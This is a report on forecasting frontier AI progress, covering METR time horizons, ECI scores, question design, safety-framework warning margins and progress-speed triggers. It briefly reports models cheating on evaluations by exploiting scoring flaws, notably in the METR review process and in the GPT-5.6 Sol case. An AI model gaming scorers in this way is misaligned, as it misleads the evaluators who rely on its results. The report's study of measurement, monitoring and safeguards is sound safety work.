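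A company can also withdraw a model after launching it. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off* reported in late June that Anthropic had launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and then had to withdraw them in a dispute with the US government. Anthropic relaunched Fable 5 in early July, a few days before GPT-5.6 came out, according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026). On 26 June the highest ECI score of any model was therefore 162.5, but the highest score of a publicly available model was 161.7. A question with a threshold of 162 needs to specify whether the model must be publicly available.

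Then someone has to measure the model. Comparing METR's dated log of results with release dates shows how long this takes. METR had horizons for o3 and GPT-5 by launch day, but it took 15 days after release for Claude Opus 4.6, 36 for GPT-5.4, 55 for GPT-5.2 and 77 for Gemini 3 Pro. On 31 December 2025, METR had not yet published a horizon for Gemini 3 Pro, which had been out for six weeks, or for GPT-5.2, which had been out for almost three.

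The evaluation process explains some of the delay. METR first works out which tools and settings make a model perform best on a small set of practice tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. The runs could finish in a day, but equipment fails and tasks need repair. Reviewers then go through runs in which the model may have cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

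METR never reports a horizon for some models. In May 2026 its list of recent models without one included GPT-5.5, whose Pro version held the ECI record at the time. In June METR said that it could not produce a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes this case under the heading "When the Model Cheats". The answer to a question about the best horizon METR reports therefore depends partly on which models METR manages to test.

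### When the scale changes

The scale used to measure AI capability may change after a question's threshold is set. At the end of January 2026, METR replaced its original test suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and dropped flawed ones. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* compared seven models that METR had scored on both versions and fitted a line to the logarithms of their horizons. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. If the new version had multiplied every horizon by the same amount, the slope would have been 1.

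With a slope of 1.206, a model with 8 times another's horizon on the old version has about 12 times the other's horizon on the new one. A trend that doubled every seven months on the old version doubles every 5.8 months on the new one. Soon after the change, *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Recent models had also improved faster, so the new scale accounts for only part of the drop from METR's old figure of seven months.

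Revisions can also make progress look slower. One trader on Manifold's question about the 2026 doubling time noted that Time Horizon 1.1 had raised the scores of late-2025 models. Growth in 2026 therefore started from a higher base, which would lengthen the measured doubling time.

Manifold's rules for that question allow a new version of the test if it is a clear successor of comparable difficulty, but a judge would struggle to check that condition. The audit found that seven shared models are enough to reliably detect a change in slope of about 25%, but a 10% change would take about 31. METR seldom has time to test that many models twice.

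Corrections within a version also matter, and they can affect the newest models most, as METR's correction of March 2026 did. ErnestScribbler found in November that accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. A correction that large would raise a three-hour horizon to roughly four hours.

Many of these questions also depend on the same source. Of 71 quantitative results in the audit's sample, 52 came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 programme. The exact share means little because the sample covers only a selection of 62 models. But ten correct forecasts about METR's horizons may reflect a single correct judgement.

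### Saturated tests and cancelled questions

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how saturated a test is by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the error expected in that gap:

saturation index = exp(−(gap / standard error)²).

A saturation index of 0.7 or more counts as high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks studied reached that level. A 400-question test with a top score of 92% and a fifth-best score of 90% has an index of 0.95.

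That number depends heavily on Akhtar and colleagues' choice to reduce a test's size to its square root before calculating the error, so that 400 questions count as only 20. With all 400, the index would be 0.38, which they would call moderate. The count of 29 is therefore a rough guide. Question writers face a difficulty either way, because on such a test a threshold of 93% is only four correct answers above the top score.

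Keeping the test questions secret did not seem to reduce saturation, though only eight of the 60 benchmarks kept theirs secret. Tests with more questions were less saturated. Someone writing a forecast question can therefore reduce the risk of saturation by choosing a large test on which the best models still score far below the maximum.

The time horizon has the same problem with long tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the expanded suite as nearly saturated weeks after its release, and only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. The title of a November update by Kinniment and colleagues describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

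When a measure breaks down, a forecasting site usually cancels the question and returns everyone's stakes. A comment on Manifold cites an informal poll of about a dozen METR staff on the time horizon at the end of 2026. They gave only about a 60% chance that METR would still report something comparable. If it did, they put an average chance of 68% on a horizon of more than 16 hours and 29% on more than 32 hours.

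A high chance of cancellation can bias a forecast, because a horizon is hardest to measure when progress has been fast. Suppose fast and slow years are equally likely, and only a fast year crosses the threshold. The site cancels the question in 60% of fast years and 20% of slow ones, or 40% overall. Among the questions that survive, the share that resolve Yes is

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 1/3.

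A trader who cares only about bets that stand should therefore price the question at 33%, although the true chance of crossing is 50%. Someone who read that price as a forecast of AI progress would put the chance 17 percentage points too low.

Resolving a question from old results instead of cancelling it also has a drawback. A trader on Manifold's doubling-time question calculated that if METR published nothing after Opus 4.6, the question would still resolve, at 3.7 months, from the seven record models of the preceding year. That figure would contain no information about the remaining months of 2026.

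### Scores from developers

A developer's own scores come out sooner than an independent evaluator's, often on the day of release, but the developer chooses which tests to report and how to run them. OpenAI published a selection of results when it opened the GPT-5.6 preview and promised a fuller set at the general release. Anyone resolving a question about a test missing from the first set would have had to wait for the second, even if OpenAI already knew the score.

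The model also came in three versions. The strongest had a new maximum setting for reasoning effort and an "ultra" mode that works harder and delegates parts of a task. One release can have several scores on the same test, so a question about "GPT-5.6" has to specify the version, setting and amount of computing allowed. The answer can also depend on who runs the test. A question with a 20% threshold on FrontierMath would have resolved Yes using OpenAI's figure for o3 and No using Epoch AI's.

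A simple rule is to accept only an independent score and leave time for it to be published. This works badly for tests that only the developer runs, so for those the question should name which of the developer's documents counts.

### Better formats and their costs

Asking about several deadlines makes a forecaster's score depend less on where any one deadline falls. For example, two forecasters predicted when GPT-5.6 would be publicly released. Ana said 26 June and Ben said 30 September, and it was released on 9 July. On a single question with a deadline of 30 June, Ana would be wrong and Ben right, even though she missed by 13 days and he missed by 83. With deadlines at the end of June, July, August and September, Ana would get one answer wrong and Ben would get two wrong.

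The drawback is that the same traders have to cover more questions. In late April, Orrery's *GPT-5.6 released by July 31, 2026?* (2026) listed the chance of a release by the end of July at 79%, but it had only about $6,300 of visible orders, so a small trade could move the price. The four answers also depend on one event, so they are not four separate tests of skill.

A date distribution takes the idea further. Forecasters give a probability for every possible date, and the score adds up their squared errors over all deadlines:

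penalty = ∫ (*F*(*t*) − 1[*t* ≥ *T*])² d*t*.

Here *F*(*t*) is the forecaster's probability of a release by day *t*, *T* is the actual release day, and the bracket is 0 before that day and 1 from then on. If a forecaster names a single date with certainty, the penalty is the number of days they missed by, so Ana gets 13 and Ben 83. Polymarket's traders also chose among date ranges, but only the range that contained the release paid out. A bet on 22 to 28 June lost everything, as it would have if the model had come out in December.

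Asking for a date has a practical drawback. The event may never happen, so the question needs a last day and a "later or never" option, and a forecaster may have to wait years for a score.

A forecast question that asks for the best score doesn't need a threshold. If the best score rises 14.6 points a year, moving the deadline by two weeks changes its expected value by only about half a point. A late release can still change the result by a whole jump, but it can't turn a complete success into a complete failure.

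Manifold's question on the best time horizon by August 2026 shows that asking about a range of scores gives more information than asking about a single threshold. In an early snapshot, traders gave a 66% chance of at least 8 hours and a 22% chance of at least 16. In a later snapshot, those figures were 89% and 21%. A Yes/No question about 16 hours would have shown almost no change in opinion, even though traders had become much more confident that the best time horizon would reach 8 hours.

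However, the ranges should not be finer than the measurement can distinguish. Manifold's top two ranges were 16 to 24 hours and 24 hours or more. METR reported Mythos Preview's time horizon as at least 16 hours, which could fall in either range.

Measuring the window in record-setting releases instead of months removes some of the uncertainty, as in "Will any of the next six records cross the threshold?" But most of the uncertainty comes from the size of the jumps and would remain even if releases were regular. Counting all releases is worse than counting only records. A window of 12 releases would have lasted more than three months during o1's lead but only about seven weeks during Claude Fable 5's. A company could also close the window early by releasing several small models.

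A question can instead be conditional on a release: if this model comes out, what will it score? This separates two forecasts that a normal deadline question mixes together:

P(crossing by the deadline) = P(release by the deadline) × P(crossing, if released by then).

The formula applies to a question that depends on a single model. Polymarket asked how Claude Mythos would score when it first appeared on Arena, a site that ranks models by people's votes. Under the rules in Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Mythos*, the question resolves No if Anthropic releases no such model by the end of 2026, so it isn't conditional on a release, though it looks as if it is. If a release had an 80% chance and a released model had a 90% chance of reaching the threshold, the correct price would be 72%. A conditional question would return the stakes if there was no release, so its correct price would be 90%.

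Such questions may also have no fixed end. For example, Orrery's *Will the next Claude Mythos model added to the Arena Leaderboard debut* (2026) listed no resolution date. The condition can also provide evidence about the score, since a government may delay a model because it is very capable.

The remaining two remedies keep the deadline but add safeguards. One is a grace period, which allows extra time to measure a model after the last day for releasing it. Manifold's August question allows two months, which would have been enough for five of the six METR results listed earlier, but not for Gemini 3 Pro. Ninety days would have covered all six. With a grace period, however, the question resolves later, and a model might score better in March with tools that did not exist in December. Manifold's doubling-time rules address this second problem by letting the judge accept a late test only if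 the model gained no unfair advantage from the delay.

Moving the deadline away from expected launches helps when there is good evidence of a launch date. In the eight-week example, a deadline four weeks later removes the uncertainty about timing and leaves a question about the model's ability. Finding a generally quiet time of year is harder. None of the 18 models in Epoch AI's September table came out in January or July, but 18 releases in random months would leave two or three months empty on average. The preview of GPT-5.6 also shows that a government can move a launch by two weeks at short notice.

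### A weak question, rewritten

Manifold copied a question from Metaculus about a three-hour horizon at 80% reliability. Its short description leaves open whether a model released in December and measured in January would count, whether a later correction would change the answer, and what happens if METR changes its tasks. It also describes the horizon as 80% reliability on tasks that take people three hours or more. That standard is stricter, because a model with a three-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on three-hour tasks and less often on longer ones. One trader expected the site to cancel the question.

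The audit lists six things that a dated forecast should state. Three belong in the question itself: exactly what the forecast is about, which version of the test counts and how it relates to earlier ones, and which model, tools and computing budget count. The others concern the evidence behind a forecast, such as how far its sources are independent and how well the method predicted past results. Here is how the question could have read in February 2026:

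> **What will be the longest 80% time horizon that METR reports for an AI model released by 31 December 2026?** Forecasters give a probability for each of these ranges, which include their lower ends: under 2 hours, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 6, 6 to 8, and 8 hours or more. A model's release date is the first day on which any outside customer can use it, even in a restricted preview. Access for evaluators alone does not count. A model counts whatever its name, even if its developer later withdraws it. Only METR's central estimate counts, with the tools and settings that METR chose, provided they were available by 31 December 2026. Developers' figures and other researchers' re-estimates do not count. A METR result for an early version counts for the released model. A named judge with no stake in the question reads METR's results page on 31 March 2027 and uses the figures it shows that day, including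 corrections. Later changes do not reopen the question. If METR gives a figure from Time Horizon 1.1, that figure counts. Otherwise, the figure from its newest version counts. If METR gives only a lower limit, such as "at least 8 hours", the judge treats the limit as the estimate. The judge cancels the question if METR has published no 80% horizon by the reading date for any model released between 1 July and 31 December 2026, and a companion question asks for the probability of this. The judge also settles disputes and publishes the reasons within two weeks. A separate question covers models released by 30 June 2026, with every other date six months earlier.

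A site that needs a Yes or No can add, "Will the answer be at least three hours?"

The second rule counts restricted previews because the question is about what AI can do. A question about what the public can use should have Polymarket's rule instead. The third rule is necessary because others can get different horizons from the same results, as Fithian did by fitting a more flexible curve.

A forecast question needs a named judge because different judges can treat the same event differently. The singer Cardi B, for example, danced and mouthed the words in a Super Bowl halftime show but had no microphone. According to the law firm Steptoe, Polymarket counted this as a performance, while its rival Kalshi read its own rules more conservatively. Traders had put more than $57 million into the two markets.

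The events of 2026 partly test the rewritten version. The answer to the June question would have been the range from 3 to 4 hours, since METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview was just inside it, unless METR measured a stronger model by the end of September. GPT-5.6 Sol would have counted as released on 26 June, but it would not have affected the answer without a METR figure. A small correction to the Mythos figure could have moved it into the range below. The site should therefore use a scoring rule like the one for dates, under which a forecaster who expected 2 hours and 50 minutes loses much less than one who expected 1 hour.

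The fifth rule has the least satisfactory drawback. The judge doesn't have to decide whether two tests are equally difficult, but a new version could still move a model into another range overnight. Using only the old version would prevent that, but the question would be cancelled if METR stopped running it. The companion question at least shows how likely forecasters think cancellation is. If they put it at 40%, readers know that the main forecast isn't a complete picture of the year.

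## How should safety frameworks set test dates and warning margins?

A badly timed test can leave a company running a dangerous model before its safeguards are ready. The risk depends on how often the company tests and on how far apart it sets two capability levels. The company starts preparing safeguards when a model reaches the lower level, the warning line, and must have them in place when a model reaches the higher level, the danger line.

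### When companies have to test

Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, required the company to test every three months and whenever effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. Anthropic also wanted its tests to give warning while the danger line was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away. If a single training run used the full fourfold increase allowed between tests, only a 1.5-fold increase would remain before the danger line. At ninefold yearly growth, which Anthropic uses as an illustration in its current policy, that would take about ten weeks.

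Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer after a year. In October 2024 it admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It switched to informal estimates, arguing that capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale at the time, but said it might need numerical predictions later. OpenAI's first framework called for tests after every twofold increase in effective compute. Google DeepMind's aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of further training. The companies have since dropped these compute intervals.

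Under the 8 July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model that staff start using a day after that date could go unreported for seven months. Anthropic must publish an analysis sooner when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automated research. At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), models improve by only about one point in 30 days. But the 30 days start only once Anthropic has made that determination, and the policy sets no separate deadline for making it.

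Crossing a threshold now has milder consequences too. Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, because if one company stopped alone, less careful companies might end up leading AI development. For example, if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers the model. The company promises to delay development only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead.

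OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of risk. It defines High capability as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as the ability to open up new ones. The Decoder reported that safeguards must be in place before a High model is released, and during development for a Critical one. High can therefore serve as a warning line for Critical. But according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new text, the company had not yet specified how it would respond at Critical.

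Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 sets an "alert threshold" below each danger line. A test result at this threshold suggests that a model might reach the danger line before the next tests. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but, in the company's judgement, did not reach the danger line. The framework commits the company to regular tests but sets no fixed interval.

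Companies also define their thresholds differently. According to Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm to expect, so a model can cross the first without crossing the second. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Anterola and colleagues also cite METR's comparison of twelve published safety policies, in which nine had capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Nine said how often to test, and the other three left the timing open.

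### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by its release and to review their frameworks at least once a year. They must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of their choice. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. According to Anterola and colleagues, both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. Neither law specifies what test score or warning margin corresponds to that level of harm.

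The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires a report before a model goes on the market. Signatories must generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months and reassess their frameworks every year. OpenAI has committed to both intervals, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Companies are also expected to choose points during development for lighter tests, and they can define those points by time, compute or stage of training.

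One of its less familiar requirements is that a company estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached so far. The company may give this estimate as a probability distribution, which it could use to set its warning margin by working out how often a warning would come too late. Otherwise, a company can meet every legal deadline and still learn that a model is dangerous only after staff have started using it.

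### One model, two lines

A single jump in capability can put a model past both the warning line and the threshold. The company then gets no advance warning, even if it tests every model on the day training ends.

Suppose the lines are *g* points apart and a company's jumps follow the exponential distribution with mean *m*, as in the compound Poisson model. The first model past the warning line lands *m* points beyond it on average. The chance that it also lands past the danger line is

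P(no notice) = e^(−*g*/*m*).

The average notice is *g* divided by yearly progress, the same as if progress were steady. Random jumps delay both crossings by the average wait between jumps, so the delays cancel.

A company that gains 14 points a year in jumps averaging 3.5 points has a new best model about every three months. If it wants six months' notice, it might set its warning line 7 points below the capability threshold, which is six months of progress. This gives six months' notice on average, but about one time in seven the company will get no notice at all (e^(−7/3.5) = 13.5%). Reducing that risk to 10% requires a gap of about 8 points.

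Some notice may still be too little. The chance that the danger line arrives within *t* years of the warning follows from the same two Poisson counts as the crossing time. Here *N*, the number of new jumps in that time, has a mean of 4*t*, because this company makes four jumps a year, and *M*, the number that would end between the lines, has a mean of *g*/*m*. Then

P(notice of *t* or less) = P(*N* ≥ *M*).

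The table assumes that the safeguards take three months to build.

| Distance between the lines | Average notice | No notice | Less than three months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 points | 3 months | 37% | 65% |
| 7 points | 6 months | 13.5% | 39% |
| 8 points | 7 months | 10% | 34% |
| 10.5 points | 9 months | 5% | 22% |
| 14 points | 12 months | 2% | 12% |

On average, the 7-point margin gives the company twice the notice it needs, but 39% of the time it gives too little. To be 90% sure of three months' notice, the company has to set the lines about 15 points apart, which is more than a year of progress.

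Past ECI scores provide a rough check on the formula. If somebody had placed a warning line at random between GPT-4's score and Claude Fable 5's, with a danger line 5 points higher, a single record-setting model would have crossed both about 7% of the time. The formula gives 10%, using the average jump of 2.1 points. With lines 3 points apart, the past scores give 19% and the formula gives 24%. The formula therefore slightly overestimates the chance for the frontier as a whole, but a single company's jumps can be larger. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored nine points above the Gemini model released about a month earlier, so it could have crossed both lines even if they had been 7 or 8 points apart.

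### Choosing the interval between tests

How much frequent tests help depends on what happens between releases. If research advances steadily and only the release dates are random, an outsider who sees nothing but released models still faces the 13.5% risk. The company can avoid it by testing unreleased models. In the worst case, a model passes the warning line just after a test, the company finds out at the next one, and only then does it start building safeguards. The margin has to cover all of that time:

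margin = yearly progress × (test interval + building time).

If capability rises 14 points a year and safeguards take three months to build, testing every six months requires a margin of 10.5 points. Testing every three months requires 7 points, and monthly testing requires about 4.7. Any time needed to run the tests and agree on the result increases the margin required.

Shorter intervals leave less time for thorough tests, which is why Anthropic gave up its three-month rule. A company could instead run quick automated tests every month and run the thorough ones only when those results change noticeably or a release is near.

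Even with monthly tests, a company gets no warning of a sudden jump in capability from a new training method. It then depends on its warning margin, on safeguards it built in advance, or on not using the model.

### How long safeguards take to build

Anthropic took at least seven months to put its stronger protections against biological and chemical weapons in place. Anthropic says its teams were already building them in October 2024, and it first switched them on in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. The plan included controls on who could use a model, filters on questions and answers, later checks of conversations, and a procedure for responding to users who got around the filters. Over the same months, the best ECI score rose from 136.6 to 147.1.

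The example company would need a margin of about 23 points to be 90% sure of seven months' notice. That is nearly the full gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2, which the industry took 15 months to cover. A warning line so far below the danger line would mostly produce early alarms. Even with a 14-point margin, there is a 21% chance that the danger line is still more than 18 months away when the warning comes.

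Shortening the building time is therefore more practical than widening the margin. A company can build and test filters, monitoring and secure computer systems before any model reaches the warning line, and leave only the final steps for later. Much of this work is useful even if the forecast is wrong. With quarterly tests, the formula for steady research gives a margin of 4.7 points if the final steps take one month, compared with 11.7 points for a seven-month programme.

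The margin should also depend on how the company releases the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the expected harm from misuse by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers. The factor is lower if only trusted customers have access, and it can be higher if anyone can download the model, since users can then copy it and remove its safety training. A company that finds a problem late can restrict access to a model on its own servers but can't recall downloaded copies, so a downloadable model needs a wider margin.

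### Acting before the result is clear

Tests seldom show clearly whether a model near a capability threshold has crossed it. Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for biological and chemical weapons. In August 2025, OpenAI also took precautions with GPT-5, treating it as High capability in that area without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. Two months earlier, as its models approached the High threshold, OpenAI had described the safeguards it was strengthening.

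Anthropic's later biology trials show why waiting for a model to clearly cross a threshold is risky. The trials measured how much a model improved people's results, with the threshold set at 2 times. Claude Opus 4 reached 1.82 times and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 1.97. An equal gain would have taken the next model to 2.12, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower than Opus 4.5. Either the model was less helpful for this task or the trials were too noisy to detect a difference of that size.

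Suppose such a trial has a standard error of 0.2. If a model's true effect is exactly 2, a rule that triggers at a score of 2 would miss it in half of all trials. A rule that triggers at about 1.74 would catch it 90% of the time, and would have covered both Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The lower threshold would also cause more false alarms, since a model with a true effect of 1.74 would trigger the rule half the time.

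OpenAI's handling of Astra, the model it released as GPT-6 Astra, is a recent example of a company acting on uncertain results. In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk*). On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra (OpenAI, 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*). It isolated its test environments, restricted network access, strengthened protection of the model's weights and monitored all of Astra's work as an agent. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

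Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI was responding partly to the Astra result and partly to a security incident at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved in that incident.

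On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI had acted when it could not rule out that Astra met the threshold, which gave it 25 more days to strengthen its safeguards than if it had waited for a firm conclusion.

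OpenAI had treated High risk as a real possibility for almost eight months before August. Yet on 18 August many of its research tasks were still paused, waiting to move to more secure systems, and until recently its monitoring had not covered every training run that used tools. Early warning helps only if crossing the warning line obliges a company to start work. Precautions also add expense for as long as they last. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

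If a company plans to act once it can no longer rule out danger, it should treat that point as the danger line and measure its warning margin from there. That point may be well below the score at which everyone would agree that the model is dangerous.

### Fixed-length holds

A company can also wait a set time before it trains or uses a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejected a full stop to AI development but argued for slowing down. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wants the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve alignment, and no incident prompted the decision.

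Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that these holds would delay dangerous AI only slightly. In the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A 60- to 90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

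Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay the arrival of superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. These figures agree with Lifland's but don't independently confirm them, since both come from the same model.

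Häggström (2026), who thinks Anthropic should stop, makes a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If six more generations of models remain before people lose control, six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. This is generous to Anthropic's plan because he assumes that no research progress happens during the waits.

These estimates measure how much later dangerous AI arrives, but a wait also guarantees a minimum amount of notice, however large the jump. In the example with a 7-point margin, the company gets less than three months' notice 39% of the time. If it also leaves every model that sets a new record unused for 90 days after testing, it always has about three months to finish its safeguards. Anthropic's 14-day wait would cover only the last steps, and it applies only to research on more capable AI. No wait protects against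 theft, since the model's weights exist as soon as training ends.

A fixed wait also ends on schedule whether or not the safeguards are ready. OpenAI lifted its August holds task by task, as each task met the new security requirements. Conditions like these are a better way to ensure that safeguards are ready, but the company usually decides when it has met them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down.

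A fixed number of days is easier to verify only if outsiders know when the work would otherwise have started. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining its latest models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. An outside evaluator with access to the company's training plans could check this.

OpenAI has since moved towards setting conditions. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, argued that developers should have to document a run's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. By November the company had separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, as described in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A framework could combine the two approaches by requiring both a minimum wait at each of these stages and an outside reviewer's agreement that the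 safeguards work.

Holds can also change the size of the jumps. A hold that delays every model by the same amount does not, but if a hold makes a company skip every other release while its research continues, the average jump in the example doubles from 3.5 points to 7. For anyone who sees only the released models, the chance that a single release crosses both lines of a 7-point margin then rises from 13.5% to 27%. This is lower than the 37% given by the formula for exponential jumps, because a jump made up of two smaller ones varies less than an exponential jump with the same average.

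## Can a trigger be set on the speed of progress?

Most safety thresholds describe something a model can do, such as helping a novice build a weapon. For AI research, though, the main danger is a feedback loop in which better models speed up research, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds that depend on how fast AI is improving. Jumps can distort both the measured pace and the baseline it is compared with.

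### How fast is too fast?

Anthropic sets its threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. In the company's example, more computing power and better methods each normally multiply effective compute by 3 in a year, or by 9 together. At double the pace, effective compute would multiply by 81 in a year. Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

Anthropic's April 2026 baseline was the pace of progress it would expect without significant help from AI. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the July version adds a comparison with the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without such help.

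OpenAI's April 2025 framework refers to a "generational" improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, made in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, and the pace must last for several months. But generations vary in size. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), o3 scored 4.4 points above o1, while o1 scored 6.0 points above o1-mini.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework applies when a model has helped to speed up AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It gives no number, so two reviewers could agree that the pace of progress had doubled and still disagree about whether that met the threshold.

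Anterola and colleagues show that Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds are closer than they look. Under Anthropic's, a company that doubles its pace for a year makes two years of progress in one, which puts it a year ahead of its old trend. Under OpenAI's, a company that moves five times as fast for three months makes 15 months of progress in three, which also puts it a year ahead. This assumes that both companies use the same baseline and that OpenAI's "several months" means three. If it means six, a company would be two years ahead by the time it met OpenAI's threshold.

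### A common rule

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could all accept. A trigger should fire when a model speeds up AI progress to at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They took the fivefold figure from OpenAI because reaching it takes more advanced AI than reaching Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind's wording is loose enough to include it.

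The rule needs a capability scale, for which they suggest the ECI, and a baseline pace, *r*₀, taken from a fixed period in the past. If the period moved forward with time, a steady acceleration would keep raising the baseline and the trigger might never fire. The rule then compares a company's newest best model, with score *Cₙ* and release date *tₙ*, with the company's previous best:

*rₙ* = (*Cₙ* − *Cₙ₋₁*) / (*tₙ* − *tₙ₋₁*).

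The trigger fires if *rₙ*/*r*₀ is at least 5 and the two models came out at least three months apart.

A company that releases a better model every two months would never meet the second condition, however fast it improved. For such companies, Anterola and colleagues go back *k* models instead of one:

*rₙ,ₖ* = (*Cₙ* − *Cₙ₋ₖ*) / (*tₙ* − *tₙ₋ₖ*).

They add that if the pace never falls, it is enough to check the most recent model that is at least three months older. That shortcut can fail when progress comes in jumps. Suppose a company with a baseline of 16 points a year releases models that score 150 on 1 January, 158 on 1 October, 188 on 1 November and 189 on 1 February. In November, the company compares its new model with January's, the most recent one that is old enough, and finds a pace just under three times baseline. In February, it compares its new model with November's and finds a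 gain of one point in three months. The 30-point leap never sets off the trigger. Comparing February's model with October's as well would show a gain of 31 points in four months, or 5.8 times baseline. The rule should therefore compare each new model with every earlier model that is at least three months older.

### The Claude Mythos Preview calculation

Anterola and colleagues tried their rule on Claude Mythos Preview, using scores from the system card that Anthropic published on 7 April 2026. The scores come from Anthropic's internal fork of the ECI, which uses a different selection of benchmarks, so they don't match Epoch AI's. Their baseline was the rise from Claude 3 Opus (122) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (138) over 357 days, or 16.4 points a year.

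| Mythos Preview (161) compared with | Gain | Days between releases | Points a year | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (145) | 16 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (152) | 9 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.29 |

The official result is 2.66, because Opus 4.6 was only two months old. Neither figure is close to 5. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to set off the trigger. Its actual gain put Anthropic about seven months ahead of its old trend, compared with the year that either company's threshold implies.

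These multiples are less exact than they look. Anterola and colleagues warn that the scores they took from the card are slightly imprecise. If each of the four scores used to calculate the 2.66 multiple could be wrong by one point, the true multiple could be from 2.1 to 3.4.

The choice of baseline period matters more. Anterola and colleagues would accept either 2018–2024 or 2024 alone. On Epoch AI's version of the index, the pace was about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Mythos Preview's pace would be 2.9 times a baseline of 15 or 5.4 times a baseline of 8, and only the second would fire the trigger. The two indexes differ, so this only illustrates how the choice of years could change the result for the same model.

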